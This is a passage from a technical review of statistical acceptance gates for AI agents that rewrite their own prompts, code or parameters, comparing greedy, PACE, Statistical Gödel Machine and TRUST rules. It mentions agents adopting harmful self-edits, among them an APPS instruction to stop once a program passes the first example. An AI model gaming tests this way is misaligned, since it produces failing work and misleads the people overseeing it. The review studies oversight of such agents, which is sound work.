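### Why small steps cost so much

Confirming a gain of Δ takes a number of evaluations proportional to 1/Δ². Reaching a total gain of G in equal steps of Δ takes G/Δ such tests, so the whole sequence requires a number of evaluations proportional to G/Δ³. The allowed error probability also has to be divided among the tests. If the probability of any mistake in a sequence of ten tests must be at most 5 percent, dividing it equally allows each test an error probability of only 0.5 percent.

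For a total gain of 10 points and success rates near 50 percent, the minimum is:

| Size of each step | Tests | Error probability per test | Minimum evaluations per test | Minimum total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 points | 1 | 5% | 424 | 424 |
| 5 points | 2 | 2.5% | 2,250 | 4,500 |
| 2 points | 5 | 1% | 18,600 | 93,000 |
| 1 point | 10 | 0.5% | 88,500 | 885,000 |
| 0.5 points | 20 | 0.25% | 409,000 | 8.2 million |

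Confirming ten one-point steps takes about 2,100 times as many evaluations as confirming one ten-point step. The smaller step size multiplies the number by 1,000, and dividing the allowed error among the ten steps roughly doubles it. These totals cover only the candidates that turn out to be improvements. Rejecting a candidate also requires evaluations, and AIDE² rejected 92 of its 99 proposals.

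Running both versions on the same tasks lowers all these figures, but the total still grows as G/Δ³ if their results differ on a fixed share of tasks. The total grows only as G/Δ² if each candidate fixes some failures and introduces none, because each test then needs a number of evaluations proportional to 1/Δ. Ten one-point improvements of this kind need only about 12,800 evaluations.

### Testing many changes at once

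The system could instead adopt ten changes and compare the last version with the first. If the changes really add up to 10 points, that comparison again needs about 424 evaluations.

A harmful change can still go unnoticed in a batch. For example, nine changes might each have added 1.5 points while the tenth removed 3.5. If the batch fails the test, the system must discard all of it or search for the harmful changes. Searching takes more evaluations because smaller groups of changes have smaller effects, which are harder to detect. Later changes may also depend on earlier ones. Wu and colleagues add that restoring an old version doesn't recover the resources already spent or the opportunities the system would have had on a different path.

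A bigger difficulty is finding ten changes that add up to 10 points without testing each one carefully. Suppose half of all candidates add a point and half remove one. Adopting them all gains nothing on average. Evaluating the current and modified versions 500 times each and keeping whichever scores higher adopts 62 percent of the good candidates and 38 percent of the harmful ones, for an average gain of about 0.12 points per candidate. After about 80 candidates and 80,000 evaluations, the expected total gain is 10 points, with a standard deviation of about 6. Confirming ten steps separately would take more than ten times as many evaluations.

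But how well the filter works depends on the quality of the proposals. If nine in ten candidates are harmful, the same rule loses about 0.28 points per candidate. The batch test will then reveal the decline, but only after the system has used up the evaluations.

### Dividing an error budget

A system meant to adopt only improvements has to control its errors over the whole sequence. If no candidate has any effect and each test has a 5 percent chance of a false acceptance, the chance of at least one false acceptance is 40 percent after ten tests and 99.4 percent after 100.

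If the number of tests is known in advance, the designer can divide the total error δ equally among them. If it isn't, one of the schedules that Wu and colleagues suggest gives test number k the level

δ/(k(k + 1)).

Since 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the levels of the first K tests add up to δ × (1 − 1/(K + 1)), which never exceeds δ.

With δ at 5 percent, 80 percent power and success rates near 50 percent, the minimum average for accepting a one-point improvement is:

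| Test | False acceptance limit | Minimum evaluations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An ordinary single test | 5% | 38,100 |
| 1st | 2.5% | 49,100 |
| 10th | 0.045% | 113,000 |
| 100th | 0.0005% | 185,000 |
| 1,000th | 0.000005% | 259,000 |

Accepting a candidate in the hundredth test takes about five times as many evaluations as in an ordinary test, although the error limit is 10,100 times stricter, because the number of evaluations depends on the logarithm of the limit. The minimum for rejecting a candidate with no effect rises only slightly, from 26,800 evaluations to at most 32,200, however strict the limit becomes. Dividing the total error limit equally among 100 tests would give each one a limit of 0.05 percent and a minimum of 112,000 evaluations for an acceptance.

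The count k must include every test the system starts. Wu and colleagues require the system to record the level it will spend on a test before seeing any scores, and to keep that record even if the test fails or a crash interrupts it. Otherwise the system could restart with k = 1 and spend the same budget twice.

### The guarantee for the whole sequence

Wu and colleagues prove that such a budget limits the chance of ever adopting a change that isn't better. Let Hₖ mean that the k-th candidate is no better than the incumbent, let Aₖ mean that the system adopts it, and let αₖ be the level of the test. The proof needs one condition: whatever happened before the test, if Hₖ is true, the probability of Aₖ is at most αₖ. Then

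P(any false acceptance) ≤ Σ P(Hₖ and Aₖ) ≤ Σ E[αₖ] ≤ δ.

The first step holds because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances. The second step applies the condition to each possible history and averages over them. The third step holds because the levels never add up to more than δ.

The tests don't have to be independent, and the system may use all earlier results to design its next candidate. But it has to fix the candidate and the level before it draws the evidence for that test. It violates this condition if it uses one set of scores to pick the best of several candidates and then tests that candidate on the same scores.

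If the scoring method is fixed, the theorem also implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the incumbent's true score never falls, though it may never rise.

### Why acceptances can run out

The shrinking levels can eventually stop adoption. Suppose each test stops after at most ten discordant pairs. The strongest possible result is then ten wins out of ten, which a candidate with no effect achieves with probability 1 in 1,024. With δ at 5 percent, the seventh test has a level of 0.05/56, or 1 in 1,120, so from that test on, even ten wins out of ten isn't enough to confirm a modification.

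Proposition 1 of Wu and colleagues generalizes this. Suppose that in every test, no possible record of scores is more than C times as probable in the actual world as in a reference world where the candidate has no effect. Suppose also that the test would accept with probability at most αₖ in the reference world. In the actual world it then accepts with probability at most C × αₖ, however good the candidate is. Adding up all the tests gives

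E[number of acceptances] ≤ C × Σ αₖ ≤ Cδ.

A finite expected number of acceptances means that, with probability 1, the system eventually stops adopting changes. In the ten-pair example, C is 1,024 and the bound is about 51 acceptances, though the true maximum is six.

For longer tests the bound is useless as a forecast. With 512 win-or-loss results per test, C is 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, and a perfect record would be strong enough until about the 10⁷⁶th test. The practical limit comes much sooner, as Wu and colleagues show by calculating the power of a test with this cap. Their candidate has a gain of 0.10 on a scale where a win counts +1 and a loss −1, so it wins 55 percent of the time. Their test is a betting rule with a stake of 20 percent, which they check after 32, 128 and 512 results. They compare it with an upper limit on the power of any test that uses at most 512 results:

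| Level | Power of the betting rule | Highest possible power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5%, no budget | 28.7% | 73.3% |
| 1st test | 23.6% | 62.0% |
| 2nd test | 15.1% | 44.8% |
| 10th test | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| 40th test | 1.0% | 4.0% |

The betting rule does poorly partly because its stake is too high. For a candidate that wins 55 percent of the time, the best stake is 10 percent, and at 20 percent the logarithm of the wealth falls slightly on average. But no stake would make the rule reliable at the tenth test, where even the best possible rule would miss this improvement about 85 percent of the time.

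More evidence in each test would restore the lost power. A fixed-length test of about 1,700 results has 80 percent power at the tenth level. After that, the length has to grow only in proportion to log k to keep detecting a gain of the same size. Proposition 1 therefore applies to systems that cap the evidence in each test, and Wu and colleagues say that a lifetime error guarantee doesn't by itself force a system to stop improving. Feng and colleagues had earlier found the same loss of power in approval rules for medical software.

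### Limiting the share of bad adoptions

Gao and colleagues give a weaker guarantee, which limits the share of adopted changes that are bad. They let the significance level of each test rise with the number of changes already adopted. If R changes have been adopted so far, a test at level α uses α/(R + 1) of the total budget q.

If the next adoption is a mistake, the final number of adoptions will be at least R + 1, so the mistake adds at most 1/(R + 1) to the share of adoptions that are mistakes. This happens with probability at most α, so the expected contribution is at most α/(R + 1), and these bounds never add up to more than q.

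With 100 tests and a limit of 5 percent divided equally among them, the first test has a level of 0.05 percent, the same as under the lifetime guarantee. After nine adoptions the level is 0.5 percent, and the minimum number of evaluations needed to accept a one-point gain with 80 percent power falls from 112,000 to about 75,000. The levels can keep growing as long as good candidates keep passing, so their sum need not stay below a fixed limit and Proposition 1 doesn't apply.

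In the version by Gao and colleagues, a language model reads the history of the search and assigns more of the budget to candidates that look promising. If the model judges poorly, it wastes some of the budget, but the guarantee still holds because the system fixes each level before it reads the validation scores.

The two guarantees are the same when no candidate is an improvement. Every adoption is then false, so limiting the expected share of false adoptions to 5 percent is the same as limiting the chance of any adoption to 5 percent. They differ most when the system finds many real improvements. Among 1,000 adopted changes, a 5 percent false share means 50 false adoptions, and a change that deletes users' files counts the same as one that lowers the score by a tenth of a point. Limiting the share may be acceptable for small prompt edits, which the system can undo, but it is a poor rule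 for changes where one mistake does lasting damage.

### A ceiling created by the acceptance rule

A system may also stop adopting changes for reasons other than its statistical budget. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, study agents that rewrite their harness, meaning the prompts, code and tools around a fixed language model. Their first rule requires the candidate to make a large enough gain on tasks the incumbent fails. On tasks the incumbent solves, the candidate's average change in either direction must stay below a tolerance r.

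The rule then treats the entire tolerance as a possible loss. If the incumbent fails a share Z of tasks and the combined measurement error is e, the rule can approve a candidate only while the incumbent's score is below

1 − (1 − Z)r − e.

With a tolerance of 5 points and a measurement error of 2 points, a pass/fail system stops improving at a success rate of about 93.3 percent, because the remaining failures are too few for any repair to outweigh the loss the rule assumes.

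This ceiling results from how the rule counts losses. A candidate that repairs failures and breaks nothing is still an improvement at 95 percent, but the rule counts losses against it that it didn't cause. Cai and colleagues' second rule measures each candidate's own losses instead. They prove that it can approve improvements above the first rule's ceiling if the measurements are precise enough.

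### The cost of validation near a perfect score

Cai and colleagues also prove a lower bound that applies to every validation procedure, including those that use earlier results to choose tasks and decide when to stop. The proof of their Theorem 5 uses easy and hard tasks. Suppose hard tasks make up 20 percent of all use, and the incumbent solves 90 percent of them and every easy task. Its score is 98 percent, which leaves a shortfall u of 2 points. The candidate also solves every easy task, but it solves either 95 percent of the hard tasks, which makes it one point better overall, or 85 percent, which makes it one point worse. Only runs of the candidate on hard tasks help distinguish these two cases.

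If Z is the share of hard tasks, each such run supplies at most 8u/(3Z) of evidence on average. A procedure that approves the worse candidate with probability at most 1/8, and the better one with probability at least 1/2, has to behave differently enough in the two worlds that it needs an average of at least

Z/(10u)

runs of the candidate when the candidate is worse.

The formula gives a single run in the example and 20 runs when the shortfall is a tenth of a point. This is far too weak for planning, because Lemma 1, applied to the same two worlds with a 5 percent false acceptance limit and 80 percent power, gives about 19 runs for a shortfall of 2 points and about 410 for a tenth of a point.

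The theorem's useful result is that the required number of runs grows as 1/u rather than 1/u², because failures become rare near a perfect score and rare failures have low variance. Cai and colleagues show that a number of runs proportional to Z/u is also enough in this example, apart from a factor for the error limit. Their guarantee for the second rule needs sample sizes that grow roughly as 1/u², since its error bounds don't use the low variance.

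The candidate in the theorem removes half of the remaining failures. Confirming that a candidate halves a failure rate of p takes at least about 50/p evaluations at 5 percent error, so each halving takes twice as many evaluations to confirm as the one before. Confirming seven halvings, from 10 percent to 0.08 percent, therefore takes at least about 64,000 evaluations, half of them for the last halving. A smaller improvement at the same failure rate would take more evaluations to confirm.

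A score with a maximum also limits the number of adoptions. Cai and colleagues show that the guaranteed gains of adopted changes add up, with high probability, if the error budget covers the whole run. A system that starts at 50 percent and requires a guaranteed gain of one percentage point can therefore adopt at most 50 changes. In an endless series of improvements, the gains must shrink towards zero. Near a success rate of 50 percent, the number of evaluations needed to confirm a gain of Δ grows as 1/Δ², which is much faster than the logarithmic growth due to the error budget.

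### Can a gate allow endless improvement at limited risk?

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) studies a gate that accepts or rejects each change in a sequence of changes to a system's parameters. The paper requires the gate's false acceptance rates to have a finite sum over all steps, which keeps the risk bounded. The fractions of safe changes accepted at each step must also have an infinite sum, so that the gate keeps accepting safe changes.

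Under his Theorem 1, a gate based on classification can't meet both conditions if the safe and unsafe changes overlap and the false acceptance rate falls at least as fast as 1/nᵖ for some p above 1. Suppose the gate scores each change, and the scores of safe and unsafe changes are normally distributed with means one standard deviation apart. With a false acceptance rate of 5 percent, the best possible gate accepts 26 percent of safe changes. At the rate the earlier schedule sets for the tenth test, it accepts about 1 percent, and at the rate for the hundredth, about 0.03 percent.

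In general, the share of safe changes accepted is at most a constant times the false acceptance rate raised to some power β below 1. If the false acceptance rate falls as 1/n², the accepted share falls at least as fast as 1/n²ᵝ. These shares have a finite sum if β is above one half, which Scrivens's overlap condition allows.

Scrivens notes an exception to the theorem. A schedule such as 1/(n log² n) has a finite sum but falls more slowly than any 1/nᵖ with p above 1, and the best gate may then satisfy both conditions. He therefore adds a limit for a finite number of steps. With the same one-standard-deviation separation, a million steps and at most one false acceptance expected in total, a gate could accept at most about 87 changes on average, even if every proposal were safe. A gate that accepted half of all safe changes without error would accept 500,000.

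These results depend on the separation staying fixed. That is reasonable for a classifier that inspects a change once and cannot learn more, but an evaluator can run more tasks. With n evaluations of each version, the separation between a better candidate and one with no effect grows as √n. A fixed-length test with 80 percent power needs a separation of about 2.5 standard deviations at the 5 percent level and about 5.3 at the level of the hundredth test. Reaching the larger separation takes about 4.5 times as many evaluations. Tests that lengthen in this way can keep accepting gains of a given size at a bounded total risk. Scrivens extends Theorem 1 to changing distributions only if the separation stays bounded, so the extension does not cover these tests.

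The theorem also covers continuous changes to parameters, whereas an agent that edits source code makes discrete changes. Scrivens notes that a classifier may be good enough for a deployment of 100 steps or fewer.

Scrivens's alternative is a gate that relies on a proof. Suppose a version has a safety margin m, and moving its parameters by a distance x changes its behavior by at most Lx. Then every version within a distance m/L of it is safe. In a test on the small language model GPT-2, all 50 random changes within this distance were safe, meaning that a measure of prediction error stayed below twice its original value. Scrivens estimated L by sampling, so the guarantee holds only if that estimate is not too low.

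Such a gate proves that a change does no unacceptable harm, which is possible because the change is too small to alter the behavior much. It doesn't prove that the candidate is better, which is the question in this comparison. To move further, a system would also need a new verified starting point each time.

### Using one test set many times

The guarantees for a sequence of modifications assume new evidence for every test, but good tasks are scarce and most systems reuse the same ones. Whether reusing tasks is valid depends on what the test is supposed to establish.

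If the claim concerns only a fixed pool of tasks, Wu and colleagues prove that reusing tasks is harmless as long as the system draws a new random sample from the pool after freezing the candidate. Freezing the candidate fixes its true average over the pool, so an independent sample estimates that average without bias, even if some of the tasks have appeared before. An old sample can give a biased estimate, because the system may have chosen the candidate for its results on that sample.

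This doesn't support any claim about new tasks. An agent that memorized the answer to every task in the pool would score much higher on those tasks, and the test would correctly confirm the gain.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, give a condition under which one validation set can support claims about new data through any number of changes. Before seeing the validation data, the designer must limit the set of versions the system could ever reach. If the validation set is large enough to estimate the performance of all those versions accurately at once, it doesn't matter which ones the system tries or in what order. Each accepted change must then beat the current version on the validation set by more than twice the largest estimation error.

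A simple case shows how demanding this is. Suppose the system can reach at most M versions, and the designer wants to be sure of accepting every one-point improvement. The error of every estimate must then stay below a quarter of a point. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, with δ at 5 percent this takes

log(2M/δ)/(2 × 0.0025²)

tasks. For 1,000 possible versions, that is about 850,000 tasks. If the system can write any patch of 1,000 bytes, M is 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ and the number rises to about 440 million. The method is therefore much better suited to choosing among a modest list of settings than to an agent that writes its own code.

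If the scores are hidden and the proposer learns only whether each candidate passed, each step has two possible outcomes. At most 2¹⁰⁰ different candidates can then arise in 100 rounds, not counting variation from random choices that don't depend on the validation data. This reduces the requirement to about 5.8 million tasks, which is still a lot but no longer depends on the length of the patch.

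Gao and colleagues take a more practical approach by raising the acceptance threshold when tasks have been used before. In their main experiments, the increase reaches 2 points when every task in the sample is a repeat. This protects the system only if reuse inflates a bad candidate's score by no more than that. They don't give a way to measure the true inflation, so the guarantee depends on an assumed limit.

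One problem with collecting new tasks is that they may change over time. According to *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), the earlier error-control methods for medical software work only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. Cai and colleagues calculate that if the distribution of tasks shifts by 1 percent at each step, ten steps can remove up to 10 points from the guaranteed total gain, which would cancel ten one-point improvements.

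### When small permitted losses add up

Bio-creep, the gradual decline that Feng and colleagues studied in medical software, can happen even when every test gives the right answer, and test errors can add to it. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) stress in *Rejoinder to Discussions on “Approval policies for modifications to machine learning‐based software”* that approval rules that look harmless can allow bio-creep even when the test data are representative and don't change over time.

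Software is more exposed to this than drugs are, because manufacturers can update it quickly and often. Feng and colleagues also point out that manufacturers may gain from changes that don't help patients. Frequent updates make it harder for competitors to compare their products with the current version, and a product presented as new may sell better.

An error budget doesn't prevent bio-creep, since it limits only the number of wrong decisions, and accepting a small permitted loss isn't a wrong decision. The designer could divide the permitted loss in the same way as the error, but this takes far more evaluations, because the number needed depends on the logarithm of the error limit but on the inverse square of the tolerance ε. With a tolerance of 5 points, confirming that an equally good candidate isn't worse takes at least about 1,700 evaluations. If those 5 points are divided equally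 among ten updates, each update has a tolerance of half a point and needs about 170,000. Under the schedule 1/(k(k + 1)), the hundredth update would need about 100 million times as many evaluations as a test with the whole tolerance, even without a stricter error limit.

Comparing candidates with earlier versions, as Feng and colleagues did, takes far fewer evaluations because the tolerance doesn't reset with each update. The direct comparison that confirms a batch of improvements can also detect creep. If the score has fallen 5 points below that of an old version, as few as 1,700 evaluations can be enough to detect the drop, however many updates came in between.

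## What acceptance tests did in experiments with self-modifying agents

Three studies tested statistical acceptance rules in working self-improvement loops, where tasks are scarce and most candidates are no better than the incumbent. Each compared its rule with a simpler one, usually called the greedy rule, that adopts any candidate that scores higher than the incumbent. The statistical rules prevented nearly all false acceptances but didn't always produce a better system. The studies also reached different conclusions about whether a rule must get stricter as the number of tests grows.

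### PACE: prompt edits in small models

ZayxShawn tested PACE, the betting rule that stakes half the current wealth, on three Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The models solved school mathematics problems, and a separate language model proposed one edit to their instructions per round. The acceptance rule used the same 40 development tasks every time. ZayxShawn then audited each decision on 120 other tasks and called an adopted edit false if accuracy on those tasks did not rise.

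In one set of runs, the starting instructions contained a planted harmful sentence. Removing it was a large improvement, hidden among edits of little value. The averages over five runs were:

| Model | Rule | Edits adopted per run | False | Harmful | Gain in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion | Greedy | 3.4 | 42% | 33% | 57 points |
| 1.5 billion | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 57 points |
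| 3 billion | Greedy | 3.0 | 30% | 10% | 54 points |
| 3 billion | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 74 points |

The 20-point difference for the larger model is weak evidence, because the greedy runs had a standard deviation of 30 points. A fixed-length paired test did as well as PACE on both models. PACE's advantage was early stopping, which let it use about 18 percent fewer evaluations than the greedy rule.

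In the other runs, no large improvement was available, and the models answered with some randomness. Over three runs per model, the greedy rule adopted an average of 13 to 21 edits per run, and the audit found that 72 to 100 percent of them were false. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy, while the largest lost none. PACE adopted no edits with the largest model and one edit across three runs with each of the other two. The published averages imply that both of those edits were false.

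*Masked Erosion* (2026) gives a formula that helps explain why the greedy rule adopts so many useless edits. If two versions are identical and their scores tie with probability π, the rule adopts the new one with probability (1 − π)/2. When there are 40 tasks and the versions' results differ on a quarter of them on average, π is about 13 percent, so the rule adopts about 44 percent of edits that do nothing.

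Forty tasks were enough for PACE only because the planted gain was so large. If a candidate gains 57 points and breaks nothing, the theoretical minimum at 5 percent error is between five and six pairs. For the same candidate, PACE needs eight repairs, which takes about 14 tasks on average. But PACE can't adopt a candidate that never gets at least eight tasks ahead, which is 20 points on a set of 40 tasks.

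ZayxShawn also tried a milder planted sentence, and removing it gained about 18 points. A candidate that removes it and breaks nothing still fixes at least eight of 40 tasks only about 43 percent of the time. PACE gained 14 of the 18 points on average with no false acceptances, while the greedy rule gained all 18 with 17 percent false acceptances. PACE would almost never accept a one-point improvement.

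The audit is also imprecise for small changes. If two versions get different results on a tenth of the tasks, the difference between their scores on 120 tasks has a standard error of 2.9 points. The audit would then misclassify about 40 percent of true one-point improvements as false.

### The Statistical Gödel Machine: confirmation under an error budget

The Statistical Gödel Machine divides one error budget among all the tests in a run. Wu and colleagues first tried it on a problem small enough that they knew every true score. The system was a numerical integration program that could change only the number of pieces it divided the interval into, with seven settings from 8 to 64. Its score was the share of 36 integrals it calculated to within a set tolerance.

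In each of 40 rounds, the program compared a nearby setting with its current one on eight randomly drawn integrals. A screening-only rule adopted the new setting if it did better on those eight. The confirmation rules instead used this result to decide whether to run a betting test with up to 1,024 more pairs. Wu and colleagues ran 2,000 searches for each tolerance:

| Tolerance | Rule | Runs with a false acceptance | Final score | Pairs per run |
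| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻³ | Screening only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| 10⁻³ | Confirmation, 5% per test | none | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| 10⁻³ | Confirmation, error budget | none | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| 10⁻⁴ | Screening only | none | 61.0% | 320 |
| 10⁻⁴ | Confirmation, 5% per test | none | 61.0% | 859 |
| 10⁻⁴ | Confirmation, error budget | none | 61.0% | 1,021 |

At 10⁻³, confirmation under the error budget used 8.9 times as many evaluations as screening and raised the final score by less than two points. Most false acceptances probably did little lasting damage because the search could later move back to a better setting. At 10⁻⁴, screening made no mistakes in 80,000 rounds, so confirmation had no errors to prevent. Screening made no mistakes almost certainly because a setting that was no better overall never solved an integral that the current one missed.

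The tests had plenty of data to detect the differences between the agents. Solving one more of the 36 integrals raises the score by 2.8 percentage points, so no real improvement could be smaller than that. Confirming a gain of that size takes at least about 110 paired evaluations if the modified agent still solves every integral the original solved.

Wu and colleagues then simulated searches with smaller effects and at most 512 results per test. Some candidates were strong improvements, while others were weak improvements, had no effect or did harm. On a scale where a win counts +1 and a loss −1, the strong improvements were worth either 0.25 or 0.10. When the mix of candidates didn't depend on earlier adoptions, the results were:

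| Strong improvement | Rule | Runs with a false acceptance | Improvements adopted per run | Total gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 5% per test | 3.95% | 5.36 | 1.30 |
| 0.25 | Error budget | 0.15% | 5.03 | 1.25 |
| 0.10 | 5% per test | 3.95% | 1.30 | 0.12 |
| 0.10 | Error budget | 0.15% | 0.32 | 0.03 |

At 5 percent error, confirming a gain of 0.25 takes at least 67 results on average, well below the cap of 512. Confirming a gain of 0.10 takes at least 420, which leaves almost no room for a stricter error limit. The error budget therefore reduced the total gain only slightly when the improvements were large, but by about three quarters when they were small. Nearly all the errors it prevented were adoptions of changes with no effect. Even without the budget, at most one run in 2,000 adopted a harmful change.

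### Two rounds with an image classifier

The ImageNet-100 experiment applied the method to a real model, a small image classifier. In each round, Wu and colleagues trained three copies of the current model for 20 more passes through the data at different learning rates. They picked the copy with the best development score, then compared it with the current model on 25,000 random draws from a pool of 49,968 images.

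| Round | Gain in development | Gain in confirmation | Images only the candidate got right | Images only the parent got right | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 11.7 points | 11.9 points | 3,941 | 954 | adopt |
| 2 | 0.43 points | −0.02 points | 401 | 405 | keep the parent |

On a further 12,804 images, the adopted model beat its parent by 12.0 points, and the rejected one beat its own parent by 0.04.

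Confirming a gap as large as the one in round 1 takes at least about 54 pairs, so the test had several hundred times as much data as it needed. In round 2 the models disagreed on only 3.2 percent of images, and 25,000 pairs could detect a gain of about 0.37 points with 80 percent power. A true gain of 0.43 points would have passed about nine times in ten, so the development score was probably too high, as expected for the best of three candidates. If the true gain was 0.04 points, confirming it would take at least about 900,000 pairs.

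The experiment didn't need random draws. Its claim concerned only the images in the pool, so running both models on all of them would have given an exact answer with about twice the computation. Each confirmation took about 32 seconds, while training took more than four hours over the whole experiment. For a coding agent, evaluation can be the largest part of the computation.

### TRUST: five rules on the same benchmarks

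Gao and colleagues compared their TRUST rule with PACE, two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine and the greedy rule. The agents used DeepSeek-V4-Flash or Qwen-3.8-Flash and could edit their own reasoning rules, document retrieval, memory and workflow. They worked on HotpotQA (questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles), DROP (reading comprehension with some arithmetic) and APPS (programming problems).

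Each run lasted 30 rounds, with five runs for every pairing of benchmark and model. In each round, the rule used at most 40 tasks from a pool of 200, and Gao and colleagues measured the outcome on 300 separate tasks. They also planted weaknesses in the starting agents. For example, one HotpotQA agent began with instructions to answer every question with the first article title it saw.

Averaged over the six pairings, the results were:

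| Rule | Final gain | Adopted updates that were not improvements | Improvements adopted | Largest fall from an earlier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy | 23.6 points | 45.6% | 51% | 5.0 points |
| PACE | 22.4 points | 1.1% | 8% | 0.01 points |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Hoeffding test | 2.8 points | 0% | 0.6% | 0 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Bernstein test | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| TRUST | 24.8 points | 2.8% | 14% | 0.05 points |

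TRUST had the highest average gain, although it accepted only one in seven of the improvements it tested. Most of the gain probably came from repairing a few planted weaknesses, so missing many small improvements made little difference. The greedy rule's average gain was only 1.2 points lower, and it beat TRUST in two of the six pairings. PACE made fewer false acceptances than TRUST, although it made no correction across rounds.

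On APPS, the greedy rule adopted a harmful edit because of a lucky validation sample. The edit was an instruction to stop once the agent's program would pass the first example in the problem. On the 40 validation tasks, four scores rose and two fell, for an average gain of 4 points. Six fair coin flips give at least four heads 34 percent of the time. With the edit, the score on the 300 test tasks fell from 75.1 to 67.0 percent.

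### What 40 tasks can show

The five rules differ so much partly because they need very different results to accept a candidate. For pass/fail scores and a candidate that breaks nothing, the published settings imply these requirements on 40 tasks (for TRUST, in the first round with its default error allocation):

| Rule | Repairs needed | Measured gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TRUST, 10-point tolerance | 5 | 12.5 points |
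| TRUST, no tolerance | 11 | 27.5 points |
| PACE, any round | 8 | 20 points |
| Hoeffding test, 1st test | 13 | 32.5 points |
| Hoeffding test, 30th test | 21 | 52.5 points |
| Exact paired test at the level of the 1st test | 3 | 7.5 points |
| Exact paired test at the level of the 30th test | 8 | 20 points |

TRUST accepts more than PACE because it tests an easier claim, that the candidate isn't worse by 10 points or more. Even a candidate that ties on all 40 tasks provides evidence for this claim, multiplying the betting wealth by about 9.5. When Gao and colleagues removed the tolerance in the HotpotQA runs with DeepSeek, TRUST adopted nothing. With a tolerance of 15 points, 58 percent of the updates it adopted were not improvements.

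The Hoeffding test adopted three updates in 30 runs, and the published averages imply that each was worth 27 to 29 points. This is weak evidence against error budgets, because Gao and colleagues gave the test a generous one, a 50 percent chance of any false acceptance over the run. The test accepted so few updates because it allows for much more variation than 40 mostly tied results contain. The last two rows of the table show what the exact test that Wu and colleagues used for the image classifier would require with the same budget. Even at the 30th test, it needs no more repairs than PACE needs in every round.

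None of these rules can reliably detect a one- or two-point gain with 40 tasks, because confirming a one-point gain takes at least 306 pairs even with no breakages.

### Whether stricter rules produce better agents

Preventing false acceptances doesn't necessarily improve the final agent. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) studied several acceptance rules, including PACE, in loops where Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. After the first rewrite, only 4 to 39 percent of candidates improved on the incumbent, depending on the setting. Their exploratory runs showed the decline that ZayxShawn had reported for the greedy rule when no real improvement was available, but their pre-registered runs did not. In those runs, a threshold calibrated on pilot data didn't beat the greedy rule, and neither did selecting on half the tasks and confirming on the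 other half.

Reusing tasks may explain how well the greedy rule did, because it makes the rule stricter than it looks. A candidate has to beat a score that luck has inflated. After 11 to 20 rounds, that inflation averaged 13.6 points with 16 reused tasks and 1.7 points with 256. Hu and Tang haven't shown that this is the reason.

*SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more favorable result for testing. Its agents edited a document of working instructions, and the acceptance rule used an exact paired test that could count a newly broken task more heavily than a newly solved one. In 19 of 20 combinations of benchmark and model, the edits accepted under this rule broke a smaller share of already solved tasks than those accepted under the greedy rule. The rule also produced the highest final score in all 20. On one mathematics benchmark, the score rose from 34.15 to 48.78 percent.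 Those percentages match 14 and 20 correct answers out of 41, so the gain may be only six problems.

The greedy rule did far more damage in that experiment, so an acceptance test had more to prevent. With one model, the edits made under this rule broke 36.5 percent of the solved tasks on that benchmark.

### The disagreement about correcting across rounds

ZayxShawn argues that limiting each decision's error level to 5 percent is enough. One variant of PACE, which corrected for the number of tests, missed the large planted improvement when its error level was 1 percent, and it captured 41 of the 57 points with 20 development tasks. Wu and colleagues correct across rounds to limit the chance of even one false acceptance, while Gao and colleagues do so to limit the share of adoptions that are bad.

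Wu and colleagues point out that these goals are partly different. A rule that tolerates a 10-point loss will accept more candidates than one that requires a strict improvement, but it isn't a more powerful test of the same claim. PACE's fixed limit per test lets false acceptances accumulate over a long run, and Wu and colleagues set out to prevent that accumulation.

Correction also looks less necessary in these experiments than it would be with longer tests. Suppose two equally good versions disagree on 10 of PACE's 40 tasks. The candidate then passes only if it wins the first eight disagreements, which has a 1 in 256 (0.4 percent) chance of happening. The small number of tasks makes the rule more than ten times as strict as its 5 percent limit. With no cap on the number of tasks, the same betting rule would eventually adopt between 3 and 5 percent of equally good candidates.

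In the simulations by Wu and colleagues, the confirmation tests also erred less often than their 5 percent limit allowed. About 12 of the 40 candidates in each run had no effect, and about four of those passed the screen. Only 4 percent of runs contained a false acceptance, so each confirmation test was wrong about 1 percent of the time. A system that tests 1,000 candidates with no effect would adopt about four of them at an error rate of 0.4 percent and about 40 at 4 percent. Correction therefore matters more as systems run longer and use more tasks per test.

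Correcting for the number of tests doesn't solve the problem of reusing tasks, which Hu and Tang note voids PACE's guarantee. ZayxShawn leaves the effect of reusing the 40 tasks to be measured by experiment. Gao and colleagues showed how severe the effect of reuse can be by letting a greedy agent use the same 20 HotpotQA tasks to propose and validate changes. Its validation score rose by 24.4 points, but after ten rounds its score on 100 other tasks was 2.2 points lower than at the start.

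## When confirmation is not worth its cost, and when the bounds do not apply

In several of these experiments the greedy rule performed about as well as the statistical rules, and in some it performed better. One likely reason is that differences too small to detect often have little practical effect. If two versions' success rates differ by 0.1 percentage points, finding the better one takes at least 4.2 million evaluations, while picking the worse one loses one success in every 1,000 tasks. A designer could reasonably run a benchmark once, adopt whichever version scores higher, and use the evaluations saved to find better candidates.

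### What a wrong choice loses

The expected loss from this rule is the gap multiplied by the chance of a wrong choice. Let Δ be the gap and s the standard error of the measured difference. The worse version scores higher with probability Φ(−Δ/s), where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. The expected loss is then

Δ × Φ(−Δ/s).

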